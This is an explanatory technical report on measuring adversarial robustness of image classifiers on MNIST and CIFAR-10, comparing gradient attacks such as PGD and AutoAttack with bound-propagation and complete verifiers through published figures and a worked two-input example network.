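# Comparing complete verifiers, bound propagation and gradient attacks as measures of robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10

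## What do the three methods measure?

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Neural networks that label ordinary test images almost perfectly can still misclassify copies of those images with changes too small for a person to notice. Such a copy is called an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust on an image when no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of it. Three families of methods measure this property. An attack searches for an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier computes a bound that may prove that none exists. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or an adversarial example. These methods can return very different percentages for the same trained network, largely because each leaves the robustness of some images undecided.

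### Images, networks and allowed changes

Most comparisons use two small image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Each dataset's test set has 10,000 images. A network receives an MNIST image as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and a CIFAR-10 image, which has three colour channels, as a list of 3,072.

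The networks are mostly feed-forward ReLU networks, which *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), defines layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and then applies ReLU(t) = max(t, 0) to every entry. The last layer omits the ReLU, and its entries are the class scores. Since a ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or returns zero, the scores are linear functions of the pixels within any region where no ReLU switches between those two states, a property verifiers depend on heavily.

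The perturbation radius ε limits how far each pixel may change, and all pixels may change at once. The allowed region around an image x consists of every x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ 1 for each pixel j. The first condition describes a cube, called an ℓ∞ ball, and the second clips it to valid pixel values. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) includes this clipping explicitly. Clipping matters a good deal on MNIST because most of a digit image is black background with value 0. At ε = 0.1, such a pixel ranges over [0, 0.1], half the width of the unclipped range [−0.1, 0.1]. A verifier that ignores the clipping has to prove robustness over a larger region than necessary, and an attack that ignores it may return an input with invalid pixel values.

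The usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses all four to match the recent literature, and *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods, reports results at the same values. Image files store brightness in 256 levels, so 2/255 is a change of two levels per colour value, while 0.3 is a change of more than 76. Digits tolerate such large changes because they are nearly black and white. Once the radius ε reaches 0.5, a uniformly grey picture lies in the allowed region of every test image. The network can give that picture only one label, so it can be robust on images of at most one class, and its exact robust accuracy cannot rise much above a tenth.

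### The margin, and what each verdict establishes

Let y be the true class of x and f the vector of scores. The margin at x′ is the true class's score minus the highest other score:

m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of f_i(x′).

The classification is correct when the margin is positive. The network is therefore robust on x exactly when the smallest margin in the allowed region,

M(x) = min of m(x′) over all allowed x′,

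is positive. Li and colleagues split this into one minimisation for each rival class, nine of them on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and M(x) is the smallest of the nine results. Conventions differ slightly on ties. Tjeng and colleagues count x′ as adversarial only if the true class falls strictly below a rival, whereas a margin of exactly zero counts as an error here; the choice affects only images with M(x) = 0.

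Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ask the same worst-case question with the training loss in place of the margin, so the adversary picks the allowed perturbation that makes the loss largest. Only the sign of the margin decides whether an input is an adversarial example, and a high loss does not always mean that the input is misclassified. With the usual cross-entropy loss, log(1 + Σ exp(f_i − f_y)) summed over the rival classes, every misclassified input has a loss of at least log 2, about 0.69, but some correctly classified inputs do too. For example, if nine rivals each trail the true class by 1, the loss is about 1.46 even though the margin is 1.

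Finding that sign for the worst allowed input is hard. Li and colleagues note that complete verification of these networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that only bound M(x) from one side.

An attack gives an upper bound on M(x), because the margin m(x′) at any allowed input x′ is at least M(x). If the attack finds an x′ whose margin is zero or negative, the network is not robust on x, and anybody can check this by running the network on x′. If it finds none, the margin may still be negative at an allowed input the attack did not try. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues point out in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that inferring robustness from a failed attack confuses an unsuccessful heuristic search with a statement about every point in the region.

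Incomplete verifiers compute a lower bound L(x) on M(x). If L(x) is positive, M(x) is too, so the network is robust on x. If L(x) is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive because either an adversarial example exists or the bound is too loose to rule one out. Linear bound propagation is the main incomplete method.

A complete verifier determines the sign of M(x) itself. Given enough time, it returns a proof or an adversarial example for every image. In practice users set a time limit, and Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier then behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of the cases. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it resolves more cases when the limit is longer.

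A verifier is sound if every claim of robustness it makes is true, and complete if it would settle every case given unlimited time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "undecided" to everything is sound. Some unsound tools have practical uses. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an entrant called SobolBox that estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and searching. It reports a property as proved if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound, because the true range may extend beyond the outputs the tool found.

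SuperSimple, an entrant in the same competition, is a simple chain of an attack and an incomplete verifier. It first runs PGD, an attack that follows the gradient, and returns any counterexample it finds. If PGD finds none, it tries two bound-propagation methods, CROWN and then α-CROWN, and reports a proof if the bounds suffice. Otherwise it answers "unknown". A competition tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools contradict each other, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that claims a violation, and they check its counterexample by running the network. This is sensible because a counterexample is a single input, whereas a proof covers infinitely many.

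### From verdicts to percentages

Counting verdicts over a test set gives three accuracies. Exact robust accuracy is the share of test inputs with M(x) > 0. Attack accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and on which a given attack finds no adversarial example. Certified accuracy is the share that a given verifier proves robust. An image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation counts as a failure in all three, because the allowed region includes the original image.

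The order of the three follows from the verdicts. Write V for the set of test inputs that the verifier proves robust, R for the set on which the network really is robust, and A for the set that survives the attack. If the verifier is sound, every input in V is also in R. If an input is in R, it has no adversarial example for the attack to find, so it is also in A. Dividing the sizes of these sets by the number of test inputs gives

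certified accuracy ≤ exact robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

The inequality is guaranteed only when all three methods use the same network, radius and test inputs. If an evaluation attacks all 10,000 test images but verifies only a random 1,000 to save time, the two accuracies are measured on different sets. For a certified accuracy near 65%, the smaller sample alone gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

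The inputs in A but outside V are undecided, and their share of the test set is the width of the interval that contains the exact robust accuracy. Melis and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture at ε = 2/255. The first, which they call the teacher, went through adversarial training, which uses perturbed images found by an attack. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, is 72.41%, and they put its certified accuracy at roughly zero. The second, the student, went through certified training, which also penalises loose bounds. It scores 68.39% under attack and 65.08% certified, so only about 330 images in 10,000 remain undecided. The teacher is four points ahead on attack accuracy and far behind on certified accuracy, but neither comparison shows which network is more robust, because the student's exact robust accuracy lies between 65.08% and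 68.39% and the teacher's could be above or below that range.

The teacher's "roughly zero" certified accuracy is also based on only ten images, none of which the verifier proved robust within 1,000 seconds. A verifier that could prove a quarter of all test images robust would still prove none of ten random ones about one time in eighteen. The true certified accuracy is surely low, but ten images are too few to distinguish 0% from, say, 10%.

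Some papers report errors instead of accuracies. Tjeng and colleagues define adversarial error as 100% minus adversarial accuracy, their name for exact robust accuracy. Converting error to accuracy swaps the bounds, so the lower bound on error that adversarial examples give becomes an upper bound on accuracy. Here are their figures for one MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, at ε = 0.1.

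| Reported as an error | Value | Converted to an accuracy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error, no perturbation | 4.18% | Ordinary accuracy | 95.82% |
| Lower bound from PGD | 11.51% | Attack accuracy | 88.49% |
| Lower bound from the complete verifier's adversarial examples | 14.36% | Upper bound on exact robust accuracy | 85.64% |
| Upper bound from the complete verifier's proofs | 30.81% | Certified accuracy | 69.19% |

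The last two rows leave 1,645 images (16.45% of the test set) undecided because the verifier reached its 1,200-second limit. Results from different tools can be combined, since a sound proof or a valid adversarial example holds regardless of which program produced it. An earlier incomplete verifier had proved 372 of these images robust. Adding them raises the certified accuracy to 72.91% and leaves 1,273 images undecided. For a small convolutional network at the same radius, the two bounds on robust error met at 4.38%, so the exact robust accuracy is 95.62%. The network misclassifies 1.89% of the images without any perturbation, so perturbations account for the other 2.49 percentage points of error.

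Papers name these quantities differently, which can mislead readers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses "verified robust accuracy" for what this report calls certified accuracy, the share of test points that are correctly classified and certified. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share that a verifier certifies, which is a lower bound on the true figure. Melis and colleagues, like much of the field, use "empirical" for robustness against attacks, which gives an upper bound. Readers therefore need to check whether a verifier or an attack produced the number.

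### Limits of the quantity

Even the exact robust accuracy, if it could always be computed, would describe only the images tested. A proof covers the small region around one test image, so a new image needs a new proof. The percentage generalises only as far as the test set is a fair sample of the images that matter, and competition benchmarks are often deliberately unrepresentative. For example, a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark of small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 uses 100 images per network, drawn after removing every image on which a heavy PGD attack succeeded and every image that a basic bound-propagation method could verify. The share of these images that a tool verifies measures its performance on hard cases and cannot serve as a certified accuracy.

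The quantity also covers only one kind of change to an image. Shifting a handwritten 7 sideways by one pixel turns some white pixels black, changing each by nearly 1, far more than a radius of 0.3 allows, but any reader still sees the same 7. Mądry and colleagues and Tjeng and colleagues both leave better definitions of perceptual similarity to future research. Even for ℓ∞ perturbations, a result holds only up to its radius. Mądry's group trained its public MNIST network against PGD at a radius of 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) predicts that the network will do poorly against PGD at any larger radius, and also attacks it with perturbations limited by the sum of all pixel changes instead of the largest one.

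A proof usually applies to the network as a mathematical function, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) found that current verifiers do not cover every way deployed hardware and software may execute it.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A toy problem makes it possible to run all three methods on the same case. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range over [−1, 1] around the centre (0, 0), so the radius is 1 and no clipping applies. The network has two hidden neurons, and its margin is

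m(x₁, x₂) = c − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

One can read c as the score of the true class and the sum of the two ReLU terms as the score of its only rival. The four test inputs share the same centre and allowed square and differ only in c, which is 1.9, 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 and acts as a third feature that perturbations are not allowed to change. At the centre both ReLU terms are zero and the margin equals c, so the network classifies all four inputs correctly, for an ordinary accuracy of 100%. Its exact robust accuracy depends on how large the sum of the two ReLU terms can get at any single point in the square.

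## How does projected gradient descent look for adversarial examples, and when does it miss them?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at or near the original image and repeatedly changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises the network's loss. Whenever a step leaves the allowed region, the attack moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. The user chooses the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of starts. Poor choices make the attack miss adversarial examples, so the attack accuracy is too high.

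### One step of the attack

Write x for the original image, xᵗ for the attack's image after t steps, L for the loss and α for the step size. For the ℓ∞ ball, Mądry and colleagues give the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ))).

The gradient ∇L(xᵗ) has one entry per pixel, measuring how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute all the entries. The sign function turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by α. The projection Π then clips each pixel j to the interval from max(0, xⱼ − ε) to min(1, xⱼ + ε).

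Taking the sign discards the sizes of the gradient entries, which would not matter if the loss were linear. Each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the loss would increase most if every pixel moved the full distance in its favourable direction, however small its gradient. According to Mądry's group, the sign also makes the step size easier to choose in practice. A signed step of 0.01 changes a pixel by 0.01 on any network, while raw gradients can differ between networks by orders of magnitude.

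The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. It finds the worst allowed input when the loss is linear over the whole region. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes wherever a neuron switches on or off, so PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

### The attack on the example network

In the two-input network from the previous section, PGD searches for inputs that increase ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), since a larger sum lowers the margin. There are only two classes, so PGD steps in the same direction whether it increases the cross-entropy loss or decreases the margin. The diagonals divide the square into quarters, and the sign of each gradient component is constant inside each quarter.

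| Start in the | Active neurons | Direction of each step | Where PGD ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| right quarter | both | (+1, 0) | the edge x₁ = 1 |
| top quarter | the first | (+1, +1) | (1, 1) |
| bottom quarter | the second | (+1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| left quarter | neither | (0, 0) | where it started |

At the centre both neurons receive an input of 0, where ReLU has no derivative. Software usually sets the derivative there to zero, so PGD started at the centre never moves. It finds no adversarial example for any of the four inputs, which gives an attack accuracy of 100%. But for c = 1.9 an adversarial example exists at (1, 1), where the margin is 1.9 − 2 − 0 = −0.1.

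A random start avoids the kink but can land in the left quarter of the square, where x₁ < −|x₂| and the gradient is zero. The probability that k independent starts all fail is therefore (1/4)ᵏ, which is less than one in a thousand for five starts and about one in a million for ten. With enough starts, the attack accuracy drops to 75%. On the other three inputs, PGD ends at margins of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which are upper bounds on M(x).

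Following the gradient makes PGD much more likely than a random guess to find an adversarial example. For c = 1.9, adversarial examples fill about 2.6% of the square, so a random guess has about a 2.6% chance of finding one, whereas PGD succeeds from 75% of starting points. However, PGD can miss them if it takes too few steps. From (−0.9, 0.95) with a step size of 0.25, it reaches (0.35, 1) after five steps, where the margin is still 0.55, and the margin first turns negative at the eighth step.

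On a real network, nobody knows what share of the allowed region leads to failure, and the share differs from image to image. Researchers therefore can't use a formula like (1/4)ᵏ, so they add steps and restarts and check whether the accuracy keeps falling.

### Steps and restarts on real networks

On MNIST, Mądry's group started the attack at a uniformly random point in the ball of radius 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01. A mid-grey pixel that starts 0.3 below its original value needs 60 such steps to reach 0.3 above it, so 40 steps cannot cover the full range. The group also ran longer attacks and repeated them from 20 random starts, counting an image as robust only if every run failed.

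| Attack on the MNIST network, ε = 0.3 | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

For their CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, increasing PGD from 7 steps to 20 lowered the network's accuracy under attack from 50.0% to 45.8%. A PGD accuracy quoted without the attack's settings can therefore be several points higher than a stronger attack would give.

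Mądry's group conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses than PGD, though it conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. The group had run PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. In the group's MNIST results, however, using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.5 points at 100 steps. Tightly clustered losses do not guarantee an accurate count of robust images, because when an image's worst margin is just below zero, an attack that ends at a slightly lower peak can miss the adversarial example.

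Extra restarts seem to matter less on CIFAR-10, at least in moderate numbers. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that going from 5 to 20 restarts lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports 57.4% accuracy for another network, which fell to 57.2% with 100 steps and no restarts, and to 52.9% with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. The last figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the choice of images may account for part of the drop. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) later measured 54.92% for this network on the full test set, using a combination of different attacks.

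### Flat and masked gradients

PGD got stuck in the left quarter of the toy square because the network itself was flat there. The loss can also flatten the gradient. Let p_i be the probability that the network assigns to class i after the usual softmax conversion of its scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1)∇f_y + Σ p_i ∇f_i, summed over the rival classes.

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every p_i is close to 0, so all the terms shrink. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the true class's score exceeds every other score by about 20, the computed p_y is exactly 1 and the first term becomes zero. At much larger gaps, the other terms round to zero too. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can therefore stop the attack completely without changing any prediction or making the network more robust.

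Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little, but dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss made the attack much more effective. In their full evaluation of the same network at ε = 0.031, accuracy was 79.67% under a strong attack on the cross-entropy loss and 40.22% under their combination of attacks.

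Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. Many proposed defences relied on it, as *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts, and stronger attacks later broke them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists two simple checks for masking: accuracy should fall as the attack takes more steps, and white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients, should beat black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. A third check is to raise the radius to 1, where the allowed region contains every possible image, so any competent attack should reduce accuracy to 0%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an iterative attack on the cross-entropy loss still left one network for reading paper ballots with 16% accuracy at that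 radius. A network that fails any of these checks probably has masked gradients. Passing them all is weaker evidence that its gradients are not masked, since every attack used in the checks might miss the same adversarial examples.

Changing the loss removes some of these problems. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss is simply the negative of the margin, so it becomes positive exactly when a rival overtakes the true class, and it does not saturate when the network is confident. It still grows and shrinks with the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

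DLR = −m(x′) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎).

Multiplying every score by the same constant no longer changes the loss. Over 43 networks, the improved version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with CW and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, CW left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

### AutoAttack

Auto-PGD (APGD) is an improved version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, so the user sets only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole allowed region, and may halve them at fixed checkpoints. In a 100-step run, the first checkpoints come after steps 22, 41 and 57. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same over that period and the best loss did not improve. After halving, it continues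 from the best point found so far. It also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one.

AutoAttack combines two forms of APGD with two other attacks. One APGD run uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a DLR loss that targets each of nine other classes in turn. Trying several classes helps because an attack on the nearest class can get stuck in a poor local optimum while another class is within reach. On one CIFAR-10 network, switching from the untargeted to the targeted DLR loss lowered the accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced the third attack, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes and keeps those that help,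 with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on every network, without tuning it to each defence. On 49 published networks, it found a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported accuracy, which had been found using a variant of PGD with 180 restarts.

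AutoAttack works because its component attacks fail on different networks. APGD with cross-entropy trailed the best attack by 89 points on its worst network. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but only 12 for targeted DLR. AutoAttack's fixed settings can still be too weak for a given network, and Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test for new defences.

The results also differ between the two datasets. For a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group at ε = 8/255, targeted APGD left 44.28% of test images correctly classified and Square Attack left 53.10%, as expected when gradients are informative. For the group's MNIST network at ε = 0.3, both forms of APGD left 90.57% and Square Attack left 88.56%. Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients, found adversarial examples on about 200 more test images, which suggests that this network's gradients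 often point the wrong way. On recent CIFAR-10 networks with fast adversarial training, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that FAB and Square Attack added nothing to the two APGD attacks. The paper calls this "consistent with the absence of gradient masking", and the result supports little more than that.

### Test image 1365

PGD sometimes misses an adversarial example even with many steps and restarts. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example using MNIST test image 1365, a handwritten eight. The classifier was a medium-sized convolutional network trained at a radius of 0.1 with interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value through the network. PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts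 found no adversarial example within that radius, but a mixed-integer solver, which works as a complete verifier, found an image within the same radius that the network classifies as a two.

To see why PGD had failed, Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane through the original image, PGD's best attempt and the solver's counterexample. The misclassified region occupied only a corner of the allowed part of that plane. They argue that PGD with a fixed step size overshoots this corner, gets projected back and bounces between the edges without reaching it. The gradients over much of the plane also pointed towards PGD's own end point and away from the counterexample, so new starts in that area would probably have ended in the same place. The plot covers only two dimensions out of 784, so it makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

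APGD's shrinking steps address the first of these problems but don't correct gradients that point the wrong way. A gradient-free attack can find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, as it did on a larger MNIST network from the same group, tested at ε = 0.3. The network classified 93.88% of test images correctly under the group's PGD, again with 200 steps and 10 restarts, and at least 93.93% under each of Croce and Hein's two APGD attacks. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered the figure to 92.88% on its own, and AutoAttack as a whole lowered it to 92.83%. PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 105 of the 10,000 images.

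### Stopping early and recording every step

Long attacks take a lot of computation mainly because every image they fail to break uses the full number of steps. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, reduce this computation with two checks after every step. The attack stops if the network misclassifies the current image, because it has then succeeded. It also stops if it has already visited the current perturbation. Plain PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum always takes the same next step from the same point, so it would repeat the same cycle for ever. The program stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation so that it can recognise repeats with little computation.

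Doldo and colleagues tested 12 networks with a budget of 1,000 steps per image. Their version of PGD gave exactly the same accuracy as ordinary PGD on each network and used up to 96% fewer steps, although the reduction was below 2% for two CIFAR-100 networks. The median successful attack took three steps on 11 of the networks and two on the other. They note that some images need thousands of steps, so quick successes on other images don't justify a small budget. When they used the saved steps for new random starts, the accuracy of the three CIFAR-10 networks fell by a further 0.1 to 0.3 points.

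A cycle proves that the current run will never succeed, but not that the image is robust. On the toy network with c = 1.9, PGD started at the centre never moves, which is a cycle of length one. The new rule would correctly end the run after two steps, even though the adversarial example at (1, 1) exists.

The same paper claims that plain PGD often beats APGD, but its APGD result for a well-known CIFAR-10 network casts doubt on the comparison. It reports 69.35% accuracy under APGD with five restarts, while Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% for the same network using APGD with the same loss and radius but no restarts. More restarts should not leave accuracy almost eight points higher, so the two APGD runs probably differed in some other way. The savings from early stopping do not depend on this comparison.

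Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks to see which measurements distinguish robust networks from weaker ones. The experiments used a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in MNIST's format. Two networks, adversarially trained at radii of 0.1 and 0.2, had similar average losses throughout the attack, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their attack accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably measure robustness and that the step at which each image is first misclassified separates the networks better.

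This comparison is weak evidence for the conclusion about loss curves, though the conclusion may be right. The losses come from attacks at radius 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at radius 0.2. At radius 0.1, the two networks had similar accuracies under attack, 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses are to be expected. About 85% and 89%, respectively, of the images they had classified correctly were still classified correctly under attack, so there were too few failures for their timing to distinguish the networks well.

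Step-by-step records are still useful for checking the attack. If new failures keep appearing in the last few steps, a longer run will probably find more. If they stop early, extra steps from the same starts are unlikely to help, but other starts or another loss might. For an image that survives, the record lists only the points that PGD visited. On image 1365, PGD visited about 2,000 points and missed an adversarial example that existed.

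## How does linear bound propagation prove robustness, and why do its proofs fall short?

Linear bound propagation computes a lower bound on the margin that holds for every input in the allowed region, so a positive bound rules out even adversarial examples that PGD would miss. The bounds are valid but often too low to prove robustness. Most of the looseness comes from unstable neurons, the ReLUs whose input can be positive or negative within the region, because the method replaces each of them with linear upper and lower bounds.

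### Intervals

The cheapest version is IBP, the interval method used in training the network that misclassified a copy of image 1365. Gowal and colleagues describe each neuron's interval by its centre μ and half-width r. A linear layer with weight matrix W and constants b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The half-widths add up because interval arithmetic lets every input take its worst value regardless of the others. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP just applies it to both ends of the interval. The whole computation costs about as much as two forward passes.

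Gowal and colleagues use an easy way to tighten the bounds at the last layer: they subtract the rival class's row of weights from the true class's, then bound the difference in scores. For example, if the true class scores h + 1 and a rival scores h, where h lies between 0 and 1, bounding the scores separately gives at least 1 for the true class and at most 1 for the rival, which only guarantees a margin of at least 0. Subtracting first cancels h and gives the actual margin, which is always 1.

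In the two-input example network, both inputs have centre 0 and half-width 1, so each hidden neuron receives a value between −2 and 2 and outputs a value between 0 and 2. Subtracting two outputs of 2 from c gives a margin of at least c − 4, which proves robustness only for c = 4.5. But the neurons can't both output 2, because x₂ would have to be 1 for the first and −1 for the second. IBP misses this because it doesn't track that the two neurons share their inputs.

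### Two lines around each ReLU

Linear bound propagation bounds the network with linear functions of the input instead of constants, which lets it keep track of shared inputs. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) calls this family of methods linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis (LiRPA). *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a standard member of the family.

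Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. Both cases are already linear and need no approximation. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's endpoints on the interval, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it at or below the ReLU. (This α is not PGD's step size.) CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

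An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both lines the same slope. Zhang and colleagues compared it with CROWN by the largest radius at which each could prove robustness against one randomly chosen rival class. CROWN's average radius was 21% larger on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The radii were still tiny: 0.0100 on MNIST and 0.0017 on CIFAR-10, which is less than half of one brightness level.

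### From the margin back to the pixels

CROWN begins with the margin over one rival, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It wants a lower bound, so it replaces each output that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each output that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is a linear function of the values entering those ReLUs. Each of these values is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN substitutes again and collects the coefficients. It repeats these two steps until only pixels remain:

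m(x′) ≥ v·x′ + d for every allowed x′.

The minimum of the right-hand side needs no search. Without clipping, every pixel moves by ε against the sign of its coefficient, and the minimum is

v·x + d − ε Σ|vⱼ|.

With clipping, each pixel takes the lowest allowed value if its coefficient is positive and the highest if it is negative. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule for any box of inputs.

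The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN must find them before bounding the margin. For the first hidden layer, l and u follow directly from the pixel ranges and are exact. For every later neuron, CROWN runs the same backward procedure with that neuron as the output. This repetition accounts for most of the computation, which Zhang and colleagues put at O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons. On one CPU thread, their search for the largest provable radius took 3.6 seconds per image on the MNIST network and 17 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network.

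On the example network, both hidden neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Both outputs enter the margin with a coefficient of −1, so CROWN uses the upper line for both:

m ≥ c − ((x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1) − ((x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1) = c − 2 − x₁.

The two x₂ terms cancel, and the minimum over the square is c − 3, at x₁ = 1, so CROWN proves robustness for c = 3.5 and c = 4.5. The true minimum is c − 2, so the input with c = 2.5 is also robust, but CROWN can't prove it. CROWN also can't prove robustness for c = 1.9, but that input isn't robust, because PGD found an adversarial example for it.

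### auto_LiRPA

Zhang and colleagues derived CROWN for plain feed-forward networks. Other researchers extended it to recurrent networks and Transformers, but each new architecture required its own derivation and code. Xu and colleagues compare this to working out gradients by hand for every network, as researchers once did. Their library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds automatically, much as automatic differentiation computes gradients.

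The library treats a network as a graph of simple operations, such as matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU. Each operation needs only its own rule for turning a linear bound on its output into a linear bound on its inputs. In backward mode, the library applies these rules from the network's output back towards its input. If several later operations use the same value, as with the shortcut connections in a residual network, the library adds the coefficients from all of them before going further back. Xu and colleagues prove that the final bounds are sound for any such graph if each operation's rule is sound. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the library supports convolutional, residual and recurrent networks and Transformers, with activation functions that include ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and two kinds of pooling.

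Forward mode expresses every intermediate value as a linear function of the input, so it stores one coefficient per input value for each neuron, or 3,072 on CIFAR-10. Backward mode stores one coefficient per neuron for each output of interest, which takes much less memory when the only outputs are nine margins. The library can also bound the effect of changing the weights or of swapping words for synonyms in a text.

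### Optimising the lower slopes

CROWN's rule for α looks at one neuron at a time and ignores how the neuron affects the margin. α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed in *Fast and Complete*, searches for better slopes:

best bound = max over α of min over x′ of (v(α)·x′ + d(α)), with every slope between 0 and 1.

(The paper's formula has a minimum over α, which must be a mistake, since that would select the worst bound.) The inner minimum has the closed form given above, so the program can differentiate it with respect to the slopes and improve them by gradient ascent. Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so stopping the search early can make the bound looser but never wrong.

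On the example network, α-CROWN returns c − 3, the same bound as CROWN. Both hidden outputs have negative coefficients, so the bound uses only the upper lines and does not depend on α. The search cannot tighten l and u either, because they are already exact.

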